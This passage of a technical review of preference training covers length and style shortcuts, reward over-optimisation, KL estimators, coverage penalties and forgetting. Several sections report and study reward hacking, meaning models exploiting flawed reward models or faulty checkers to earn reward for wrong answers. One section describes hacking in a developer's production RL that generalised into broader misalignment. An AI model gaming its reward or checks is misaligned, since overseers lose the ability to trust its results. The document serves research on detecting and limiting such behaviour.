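Length predicts the label well in the Qwen and Gemma pairs but not in the OLMo pair. To look for other shortcuts, the researchers counted 11 style features, such as bold text and hash signs, in answers to GSM8K mathematics problems. They did this for one OLMo pair with almost no length bias and another pair with an extreme difference in style. A simple classifier using only these features scored a random preferred response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for the first pair and 100% for the second.

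Averages over the whole dataset can also hide a shortcut. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its mathematics answers and 30% of its coding answers, while the smaller model uses them in 30% and 80%. If the dataset has equal numbers of both topics, bullet points predict nothing overall. But a model that takes the topic into account can pick the preferred response 75% of the time.

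Training on the fixed pairs worked poorly. For OLMo2-1B, DPO on the original dataset raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 percentage points, while DPO on fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. Yet across the models tested, DPO separated preferred from rejected responses more accurately in the fixed pairs than in the original data, with a gap of about 27%. The models had therefore learned something that predicted the labels but did not improve their performance on the tasks.

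Style is a likely cause, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't retrain without the style differences. Instead, they drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, to make each response's source harder to recognise. This raised the average benchmark gain for three of the four models tested, for example from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B, but the gains remained well below those from the judged dataset.

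### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Subtracting a length penalty from the reward addresses only the length shortcut. The reward model may also overvalue other features, and the penalty changes which of them raises the reward most.

Suppose a reward model scores a careful 200-token answer at 10, a confident 120-token guess at 9 and a hedged 120-token answer at 7. A penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens lowers these scores to 2, 4.2 and 2.2. The confident guess now scores highest, although the penalty depends only on length.

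*Reward Bias Substitution* reports this effect in an RLHF experiment. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, using a learned reward model and a small KL penalty. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
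| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free text | 56% | 41% |

Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty must have caused the changes. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, as did the rate at which the model gave in to users. Confident guesses could explain the fall in TriviaQA accuracy, but a model that has to keep its answers short may also leave out reasoning that would have helped.

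The usual tests of a corrected reward model can miss such effects because they score a fixed set of responses, while training generates new ones. One published correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, measured across the pooled responses to all AlpacaEval prompts. But a policy chooses between responses to the same prompt. After the correction, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter responses within each prompt's set, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than the original one. When these reward models selected the best of several answers to GSM8K problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case.

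The paper proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or went too far. This holds even if the true reward of every response is known, because the outcome also depends on the reference model, which such a score doesn't reflect. The remedy is to train or select a policy with the corrected reward and measure several features of its output, including ones the correction didn't target. None of the 30 published papers it surveyed did enough of this to show that a correction had simply succeeded.

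### Why the opening tokens change most

The first few tokens of a response can act as a shortcut too. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and coauthors compared the predictions of safety-trained models and their base models at each position in a response, and found that the KL divergence between them was concentrated in the first few tokens.

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, a separate team (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern outside safety training. They used 1,000 general instructions to compare a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B model with the SFT model it started from. At each position, they calculated the reverse KL between the two models' next-token predictions. It was high at the start of the response and fell considerably as the response went on.

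Changing only the opening of a response can alter the whole answer. Suppose the reference model starts 90% of its answers with a direct reply and 10% with a question to the user, and training reverses these proportions but leaves the model's predictions after each opening unchanged. The reverse KL for the whole response is then only 1.76 nats, all from the first token, although most users now get a different kind of answer.

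The KL-penalised objective can concentrate changes on the opening tokens without any implicit bias. If the reward depends only on the opening, the closed-form optimum multiplies the probability of all responses that share an opening by the same factor. Their relative probabilities stay the same, and so do the model's predictions for every token after the opening. Concentrating changes on the opening is therefore the correct solution when the opening determines which response is better.

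Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the gradient also favours early tokens. They start from autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue a response the way it began. Once a refusal has begun, for instance, even a base model can predict much of the rest. In the softmax gradient described earlier, the push on a token's own logit is 1 − p, which is 0.9 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 0.01 for one with p = 0.99. Early tokens are harder to predict, so they get larger updates under both SFT and DPO.

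They prove that the fine-tuned model's predictions late in the response stay close to the base model's if the base model is almost certain of every token after some point and the learning rate is small enough. The permitted learning rate shrinks as the number of steps grows, so the theorem doesn't cover a long run that moves the weights far.

Real models also meet the theorem's main condition only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two Llama base models gave to the tokens of recorded responses to 256 harmful requests. These probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off much further from 1 than the theorem assumes. Lyu and colleagues argue that values around 0.5 are high for ordinary text, where many wordings are possible.

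That difference matters because a response has many more late tokens than early ones. The gradients of five early tokens with p = 0.1 add up to 4.5. Those of a hundred later tokens add up to only 1 if p = 0.99, but 50 if p = 0.5. The argument may therefore need a second factor. Similar openings may recur across many examples, so that their gradients reinforce one another, while the gradients of varied later wording partly cancel.

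Whatever the exact cause, safety training that mainly changes the opening of a response is fragile.

The preference data may also contribute, if the start of each response often shows which one people prefer. To test this, Qi and colleagues truncated every response to a fixed share of its length and trained Gemma-2B reward models on the truncated responses. The table gives the models' overall scores on RewardBench, which tests reward models on complete responses.

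| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| SHP (responses written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 67.1% |

DPO gave similar results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 before training, 24.9% after training on full Skywork responses and 25.2% after training on only the first half of each response. With only the first quarter, the win rate was 21.1%, no better than before training.

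Half of each response is thus often enough to train on, but this is weak evidence about the first few tokens, since half of a 300-token response is 150 tokens. The scores for individual categories also vary more than the totals. Keeping only the first half of the Skywork responses lowered the chat score from 80.7% to 73.2%, while the same cut in RLHFlow raised the reasoning score from 59.8% to 83.7%. Without repeated runs, it's hard to know how much of this is noise.

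Cutting every response by the same proportion also preserves the length shortcut, because a response that was twice as long as its rival is still twice as long. Cutting both responses to the same number of tokens, and excluding pairs in which either is shorter, would show how much of the signal comes from the opening text itself.

### Bias in the data and bias from training

If the longer response wins 70% of the time in the preference data, a reward model that gives some credit for length fits the data correctly. This bias comes from the data, or perhaps from the labellers' taste, and a perfect learner would reproduce it. Training adds further bias only if the model relies on length more than the data justify.

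Optimisation can also exaggerate a bias that the reward model has learned accurately, as in preference collapse. If the reference model gives two equally good responses the same probability and β = 0.1, a 70% preference for the longer one becomes a preference of more than 99.9% at the KL-penalised optimum. This amplification comes from the objective, so it isn't implicit regularisation.

The experiments on shortcuts rarely separate these effects. The fixed pairs of models clearly put a bias into the data, but the poor benchmark results could come from the model learning this bias faithfully. Low accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench is ambiguous in the same way, since length or formatting may have predicted the labels in HelpSteer3.

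Liu and colleagues weighted the training data by each pair's sensitivity to superficial changes. When they measured this sensitivity only once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs was 38.5%, below the 41.3% of standard training. Updating the measurements during training raised it to 50.0%. They infer that the reliance on shortcuts develops as the model learns. But a reward model has no meaningful preferences before training, so the early measurements may have been little more than noise. The result therefore doesn't establish that training makes the model rely on shortcuts more than the data justify, only that measurements taken before training are a poor basis for weighting the data.

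A direct test needs two features that agree on every training pair, because features that are equally accurate but fail on different pairs are more useful together than alone. For instance, researchers could build a dataset in which the better response is always the longer one. The length rule and the quality rule would then leave the same number of bits unexplained, so the simpler rule would have the shorter total description length. If the length rule is simpler, the simplest solution is the wrong one, and collecting more pairs of the same kind won't correct it.

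The test would then use new pairs in which the better response is shorter. A model that usually picked the longer response would be relying on length, but it might have favoured long responses before training. Researchers could check this with a second dataset in which the better response is always shorter. If the model learned to favour long responses from the first dataset and short ones from the second, even when they were worse, training would have led it to use the shortcut rather than an equally predictive alternative.

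Researchers could investigate why the model relies on length by repeating the test from the same starting model with a different loss or optimiser. If the reliance on length changed, the training procedure would be at least partly responsible. If it stayed the same, the architecture or what the model learned in pre-training would be the more likely cause.

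## Over-optimisation of learned rewards

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy reward (the score that training optimises) but lowers the gold reward (the better measure that the proxy stands in for). A policy that stays near its reference model should be less prone to this. The implicit biases of the training procedure can delay over-optimisation, but they don't prevent it, and some make particular errors worse.

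### A gold reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation without paying for huge numbers of human judgements. They replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which scored pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. This shows how far each proxy departs from the gold model, but the experiment does not measure how well the gold model reflects what people want.

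The experiments used two optimisation methods, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the one with the highest proxy reward is selected, so no weights change. The KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one ranked highest by a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-ranked of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, though, and the highest-ranked of 30,000 responses to this one had a gold score of 0.55.

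Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a controls the early gain and b the later decline. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the derivative of the second formula to zero shows that the gain under reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b times d. The gain returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is 2.7 times the value of d at the peak and 7.4 times the KL.

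With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at a KL of 20, with a gain of 1.8, and returns to its starting level at a KL of 148. If b is 0.3 instead, the peak moves to a KL of 106. A modest error in estimating b can therefore greatly change how much training seems safe.

For reinforcement learning, a was almost the same for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies could withstand more optimisation. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL, so the larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner. More preference data helped, but making four passes over the same data did not.

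Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model during the run. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances d add up across rounds, k rounds multiply both the distance to the peak and the gain at the peak by k. They didn't test this estimate, and expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

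### KL penalties and early stopping

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so anything that kept the policy near its starting point came from the training procedure itself, and the gold score still declined. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of different strengths, the proxy score at a given KL went up, but the gold score at that KL did not measurably improve. Penalised runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL as unpenalised runs but settled at a lower KL. They described the effect as "akin to early stopping" and warned that it could be sensitive to hyperparameters.

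This agrees with the earlier result that early stopping and a KL penalty lead to the same policies under natural gradient. PPO is a different method, so the agreement is empirical. A KL penalty can still help. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, models trained with one beat models trained without one. A penalty can do this simply by keeping a run from going far past its peak.

The difficulty with early stopping is knowing when to stop. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. By the formula, a run whose gold score peaks at step 1,000 is back at its starting score by about step 2,700, whatever the values of a and b. The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks, so the developer needs a separate measure of quality, such as fresh human judgements of the current model's responses.

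PPO has one implicit restraint, because its clipping also slows the drift from the original policy. Gao and colleagues remark that this seemed to produce less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why. They did not isolate the effect in an experiment, so the observation is only suggestive.

### When the KL penalty is not what it seems

An explicit penalty can also differ from the one in the written objective. Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so training software estimates it from sampled tokens. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined two common estimates:

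K1 = log(π/π_ref)

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ, with ρ = π_ref/π.

Both estimates of the penalty are correct on average. However, training uses the penalty's gradient rather than its value, and that gradient depends on whether the software subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss and differentiates it.

A two-response example, which is not from the paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The gradient of the true reverse KL pulls the log-odds back towards the reference with a strength of 0.22 (before multiplying by β).

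| Estimate and position | Average pull towards the reference | Training in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.22 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.08 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.30 | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty has no average effect at any β and only adds noise, because the gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. If such a model stays near its reference, something other than the nominal penalty keeps it there.

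In this example, including K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference. K3 is 0.58 for the response that the policy produces too rarely and 0.10 for the other, so the penalty discourages the response it should make more likely.

GRPO usually adds the K3 estimate of the KL divergence to the loss. The average gradient of this term is that of the forward KL for each token, so it restrains a different kind of change than the penalty in the standard RLHF objective does.

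The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with RLVR. Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward gave better results, with average relative gains of 6% for Qwen and 16% for Llama on the mathematics tests at β = 0.05. Smaller values of β generally did better, as expected when the reward is a correctness check and there is little over-optimisation to prevent.

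These results make it hard to compare β values across papers that use different software. They probably don't explain Gao and colleagues' finding about KL penalties. Gao and colleagues followed the set-up of InstructGPT, an earlier RLHF system from OpenAI, which put its penalty in the reward, according to Shah and colleagues.

### How much optimisation the data can support

The safe amount of optimisation should depend on how much preference data the proxy learned from. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, starting from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in gold reward is at most

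σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit from the data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and contain no information about the others. On average, the highest of m normal draws with standard deviation σ exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log m). Once K reaches log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the reference can't raise this limit.

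The supported KL grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit that the data place on the gain by only 37%.

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they found the highest gold score each proxy could reach. A curve based on √log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation, but a curve based on log M fit almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiment is good evidence that the benefit of more data grows slowly, but weaker evidence for the square root in the formula.

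Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that the reference model had already generated, rather than training a policy. Their budget of roughly log(pM) nats may therefore not apply to reinforcement learning, where both the gain and the decline took more KL than with best-of-n in the earlier experiments.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but its results can still get worse with more optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC (an offline method with a hinge loss) at seven values of β. In place of a gold reward, they used each model's win rate against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

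For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When β allowed large departures from the reference model, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of the first epoch, then declined as the KL divergence kept growing.

The decline during the first epoch may come from probability moving to responses that no labeller compared. It can't come from repeatedly fitting the same labels, because preference training hasn't yet used any pair twice. The maximum-margin solution is also an unlikely cause, since Sasaki and Sato's measurements suggest that DPO is still far from it after a whole epoch.

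In a toy problem, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on one preference between two sequences of actions, after SFT on the preferred sequence. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the network ended up assigning substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while both sequences in the pair became less likely.

IPO was less prone to over-optimisation and usually stayed at a lower KL, as expected given its finite target for the margin. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no decline. The 1-billion-parameter models moved much further from the reference and started to over-optimise almost immediately. Smaller models also relied more on length, one of the shortcuts described earlier, but correcting for length did not remove the decline.

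The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the data don't favour a particular formula.

The usual training measurements helped little in deciding when to stop training. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate.

A fall in the probability of the preferred responses, known as likelihood displacement, was not a reliable warning sign either. If the reference model was trained on these responses with SFT, their average log-ratio, log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)), is approximately −KL(π_ref || π), so it must fall below zero when the policy changes. In the experiments, win rates first rose as this log-ratio fell and declined only after it had fallen further.

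### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

KL is an average over responses, so a policy can change its behaviour in rare cases with almost no increase in KL. Suppose the reference model gives a certain response a probability of one in a million. The response is worthless, but an error in the reward model gives it a score of 10,000, while ordinary responses score about 0. A tuned policy could produce this response 0.1% of the time and otherwise copy the reference model. Its expected proxy reward would rise by 10, but its reverse KL would be only 0.006 nats, which is a penalty of 0.0006 with β = 0.1. The average gold reward would barely change, because 99.9% of the responses would be as good as before.

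Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in true quality. A heavy tail means that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

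The proof raises the total probability of responses that score above t to a multiple of 1/t. If that probability is 1/t, these responses contribute at least 1 to the expected proxy reward. The table compares the KL divergence this increase requires for a heavy tail, where the original probability of a score above t is 1/t³, and for a light tail, where it is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
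|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence falls towards zero as the policy relies on rarer and more extreme errors. It approaches one nat with the light tail, because extreme scores are so rare. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the KL-penalised optimum reaches arbitrarily high quality as β goes to zero.

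The reward models tested looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text under Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, found a maximum score of 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. The starting model gave this text a log-probability of about −1,340. Training a model to produce it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence from the starting model and raise the expected reward by only 0.02. A better search might still find more extreme errors.

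If light-tailed errors were independent of quality, more optimisation should have kept improving the gold score in the gold-model experiments, but the score declined. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent. In one of their examples, true quality has a standard normal distribution and the reward model is exact, except for responses within one standard deviation of the mean, where it makes large errors that average to zero. The highest scores then go almost entirely to responses in that range with large positive errors. A response near the top of the range needs a slightly smaller error to score highly, so the quality of the selected responses approaches the top of the range, rather than falling back to the mean as the paper says. Either way, stricter selection can't raise quality beyond that range.

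The theorem shows that bad policies with a low KL exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. On-policy training can reinforce only responses that the policy samples, so it would rarely encounter the one-in-a-million response above. If that response did appear, standard GRPO's reward rescaling would limit its advantage to about 8 in a group of 64, however large its reward. Both effects implicitly limit the influence of rare, isolated errors. They help less if more common responses contain a milder form of the same error, because training can then approach the extreme cases gradually.

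### Coverage and the chi-squared penalty

A reward model can have a small average error on its training data and still be badly wrong about responses that the data rarely contain. Theorists call this a problem of coverage. Let w(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) be the factor by which the policy has changed a response's probability, and let e(y) be the reward model's error. The amount by which the proxy overestimates the policy's reward is the average of e(y) over the policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most

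√(1 + χ²(π || π_ref)) × √(average of e(y)² under π_ref),

where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of w² under the reference model, minus 1. The second factor is small if the reward model is accurate on the reference model's responses. The first shows how much the policy can magnify the remaining errors. KL averages the logarithm of w, so it hardly registers a large increase in the probability of a rare response.

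The table shows the difference for the response with an original probability of one in a million.

| New probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.006 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.082 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 1.06 | 10,000 |

Suppose that the reward model overestimates this response by 10 points and is right about all the others. Its average squared error under the reference model is only 0.0001, too small to notice in testing. If a policy produces the response 10% of the time, the reward model overestimates the policy's average reward by 1 point, the most that the inequality allows. The forward KL penalises such a change even less than the reverse KL does, which is a drawback of the usual GRPO penalty.

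Replacing the KL term in the RLHF objective with (β/2)χ² changes the optimal policy from an exponential function of the reward to a linear one:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × (1 + (r(x, y) − r̄)/β),

where r̄ is the reference model's average reward. (If the bracket is negative for some responses, they get zero probability and the constant changes.) If the rare response scores 10 and all others 0, the KL-penalised optimum produces it 2% of the time at β = 1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.5. Under the chi-squared penalty, its probability is about 0.001% and 0.002%. The penalty can't tell an error from a discovery, so it holds back an excellent rare response just as firmly.

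Chi-squared preference optimisation, which Audrey Huang and coauthors proposed in 2024, brings this idea to DPO by replacing log w with w + log w in the margin. The added w gives large increases in a response's probability more weight in the margin. They prove that the resulting policy can perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. But the logarithm still lets the margin grow without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, so unanimous labels remain a problem unless the method also caps the margin.

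### Discounting uncertain rewards

The coverage argument is a form of pessimism, which here means lowering a response's estimated reward when the estimate is uncertain. For example, a reward model might give one response an estimated reward of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1, and another 1.3 with a standard error of 0.8. Subtracting one standard error from each leaves 0.9 and 0.5, so the first response now ranks higher.

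The model in Aouad and colleagues shows why a discount can be needed. In their set-up, if the proxy were the exact average of the gold reward given all the preference data, any policy trained on those data would have equal expected gold and proxy rewards, so over-optimisation would be impossible. But a real reward model is a single fitted function, and it may give a confident score where the data justify only a guess. Training then favours responses whose guessed scores are too high. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Banghua Zhu and coauthors, in which a policy trained on an ordinary fitted reward can fail while a pessimistic version succeeds, provided that the data cover good responses.

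One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends reducing the score when the models disagree. This fails when all the models share an error, which is more likely if they started from the same language model and learned from the same comparisons. Jacob Eisenstein and coauthors state in the title of a later paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

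In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), Zhihan Liu and coauthors showed that adding an SFT term to DPO makes it pessimistic without estimating uncertainty. They start from a cautious rule, which is to use, among the rewards that fit the labels about equally well, the one that gives the trained policy the smallest lead over a baseline policy.

For a reward r, the optimal policy π has a KL-penalised value of β log Z(x). By the closed form, a baseline response y has a reward of β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Subtracting one from the other cancels β log Z(x), so the lead is

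−β × average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the baseline's responses.

The reference model is fixed, so shrinking this lead means raising the probability of the baseline's responses, which is what SFT does. If the preferred responses in the dataset are the baseline, the result is the usual DPO loss with an SFT term.

Importance sampling addresses the mismatch between the data and the policy directly. It gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce, so that offline training behaves more like on-policy training. The weight is the probability of the responses under the policy divided by their probability under the model that wrote them. For long responses, the weights become extreme. If the policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the weight is about 17,000. Developers therefore have to cap the weights, which brings back some of the mismatch.

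The three remedies for DPO need different information. The SFT term uses only the recorded responses, but it pulls the policy towards them even when the model could write something better. The chi-squared penalty needs the reference model's probabilities, and it protects the policy only if the reference model's responses resemble those in the preference data. Exact importance weights need the probabilities of the responses under the model that wrote them, which public datasets rarely include. None of the three helps with consistent labelling errors, because these look like good evidence.

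### Errors shared across prompts

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update for one prompt changes its answers to others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied how this affects reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Their experiments used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with a deliberately faulty checker.

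The KL-penalised optimum keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions, so it would inherit any reward hacking from the starting model. Actual training departs from this optimum, partly because of shared weights.

Suppose that a wrong answer is equally likely on every prompt, that an update on one prompt affects every prompt equally, and that the policy passes the checker 60% of the time. The wrong answer's advantage is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on prompts where the checker accepts it and −0.6 on prompts where the checker rejects it. If the checker accepts it on 10% of prompts, its average advantage is 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.5, so training suppresses the answer, even on the prompts that reward it. If the checker accepts it on 90% of prompts, the average is +0.3. In general, the average advantage is the share of prompts on which the checker accepts the answer minus the pass rate. Training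 can therefore reinforce an answer at first and suppress it later, as the pass rate rises.

To test this, the researchers trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted one wrong answer for each problem. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the checker's error rate constant. The hack fraction is the probability that a rewarded answer is wrong, averaged over problems.

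| Setting | Hack fraction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.128 | 44% |
| After, a different wrong answer for each problem | 0.025 | 97% |
| After, one wrong answer for all problems | 0.160 | 84% |

The last row is an average over ten runs that varied widely, and the median was below the starting value. Amplification was clearer at three times the learning rate, where the hack fraction rose in every run, by 0.60 on average. GRPO with sampled answers gave a similar increase. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared the wrong answer no longer mattered, so the shared weights must have caused the difference.

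The direction of the effect also depends on the learning rate. At the two highest rates with the Adam optimiser, training amplified even wrong answers that were accepted on only one problem. The simple rule compares the share of prompts on which a wrong answer is accepted with the pass rate. It holds only if the model is equally likely to give that answer on every prompt. Otherwise, prompts on which the model already tends to give it count for more.

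A KL penalty can lower accuracy by removing a useful implicit bias. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 returned the policy to the original mix of right and wrong answers, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

Li and colleagues advise first fixing the errors that the model makes across many prompts. They compared two corrections to a checker, each of which removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. Removing a single answer accepted on every prompt led to higher accuracy than removing scattered ones, by 8 percentage points at the lower learning rate and 38 at the higher one.

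By the same reasoning, shared gradients should tend to cancel out a reward model's mistake about one unusual prompt, which is a random error. They should reinforce a systematic error, such as a preference for long or confident answers, because it applies to nearly every prompt. Nobody has tested learned rewards in this way. The evidence comes from a tiny network with two-digit answers and errors that the researchers planted, so its relevance to large models remains a hypothesis.

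### Reward hacking in a developer's own training

In the 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and coauthors describe reward hacking in Anthropic's own training environments. Li and colleagues cite its finding that the hacking generalised into broader misalignment. The environments were programming tasks with automatic scoring, so this is another result about verifiable rewards, not human preferences.

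The paper shows that reinforcement learning on a large model can lead to reward hacking despite any bias towards nearby solutions. It can't show whether the training procedure made hacking more or less likely, because that would require runs with the same rewards and a different optimiser, loss or source of responses. Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers had also given the model information about ways to hack. With this information, a policy that hacks may be among the closest ones with a high reward, in which case a preference for nearby solutions would not prevent hacking.

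## Retained abilities and behaviour on new prompts

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers to prompts unlike any in the training data, because the same weights produce every answer. The model may lose abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or behave in new ways on unfamiliar prompts. A bias towards nearby solutions should limit both effects, but a policy can stay close to the reference model on the training prompts and still move far from it on others. Most evidence on forgetting comes from RLVR and most evidence on unexpected generalisation comes from SFT, so neither applies directly to preference training.

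### The forgetting law

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. They tested it on six unrelated benchmarks of abilities such as general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Across dozens of runs with different settings, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities as they improved on the new task. The SFT models lost more as they improved, and in mathematics their earlier abilities fell sharply even with a small gain. On the chemistry questions, this trade-off was no better for SFT models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

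To look for the cause, they built a task small enough to train hundreds of networks to convergence. Each network sees a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The networks first learned this task together with classifying pictures of clothing, then trained on the digits alone. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the clothing pictures.

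The forward KL from the starting network, measured only on the digits, predicted this forgetting well. The table shows R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
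| Weight change, weighted by sensitivity on the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in hidden activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

In the language models, forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in the measurements, and they call the relationship an empirical forgetting law.

The comparison between measures comes only from the digit problem, where forward KL did barely better than reverse KL, so it is weak evidence for preferring either. The poor result for sensitivity-weighted weight change is more surprising, because for small changes that measure should approximate the KL divergence on the old task, which ought to predict forgetting better than anything measured on the new task. The weights had probably changed too much for the approximation to hold.

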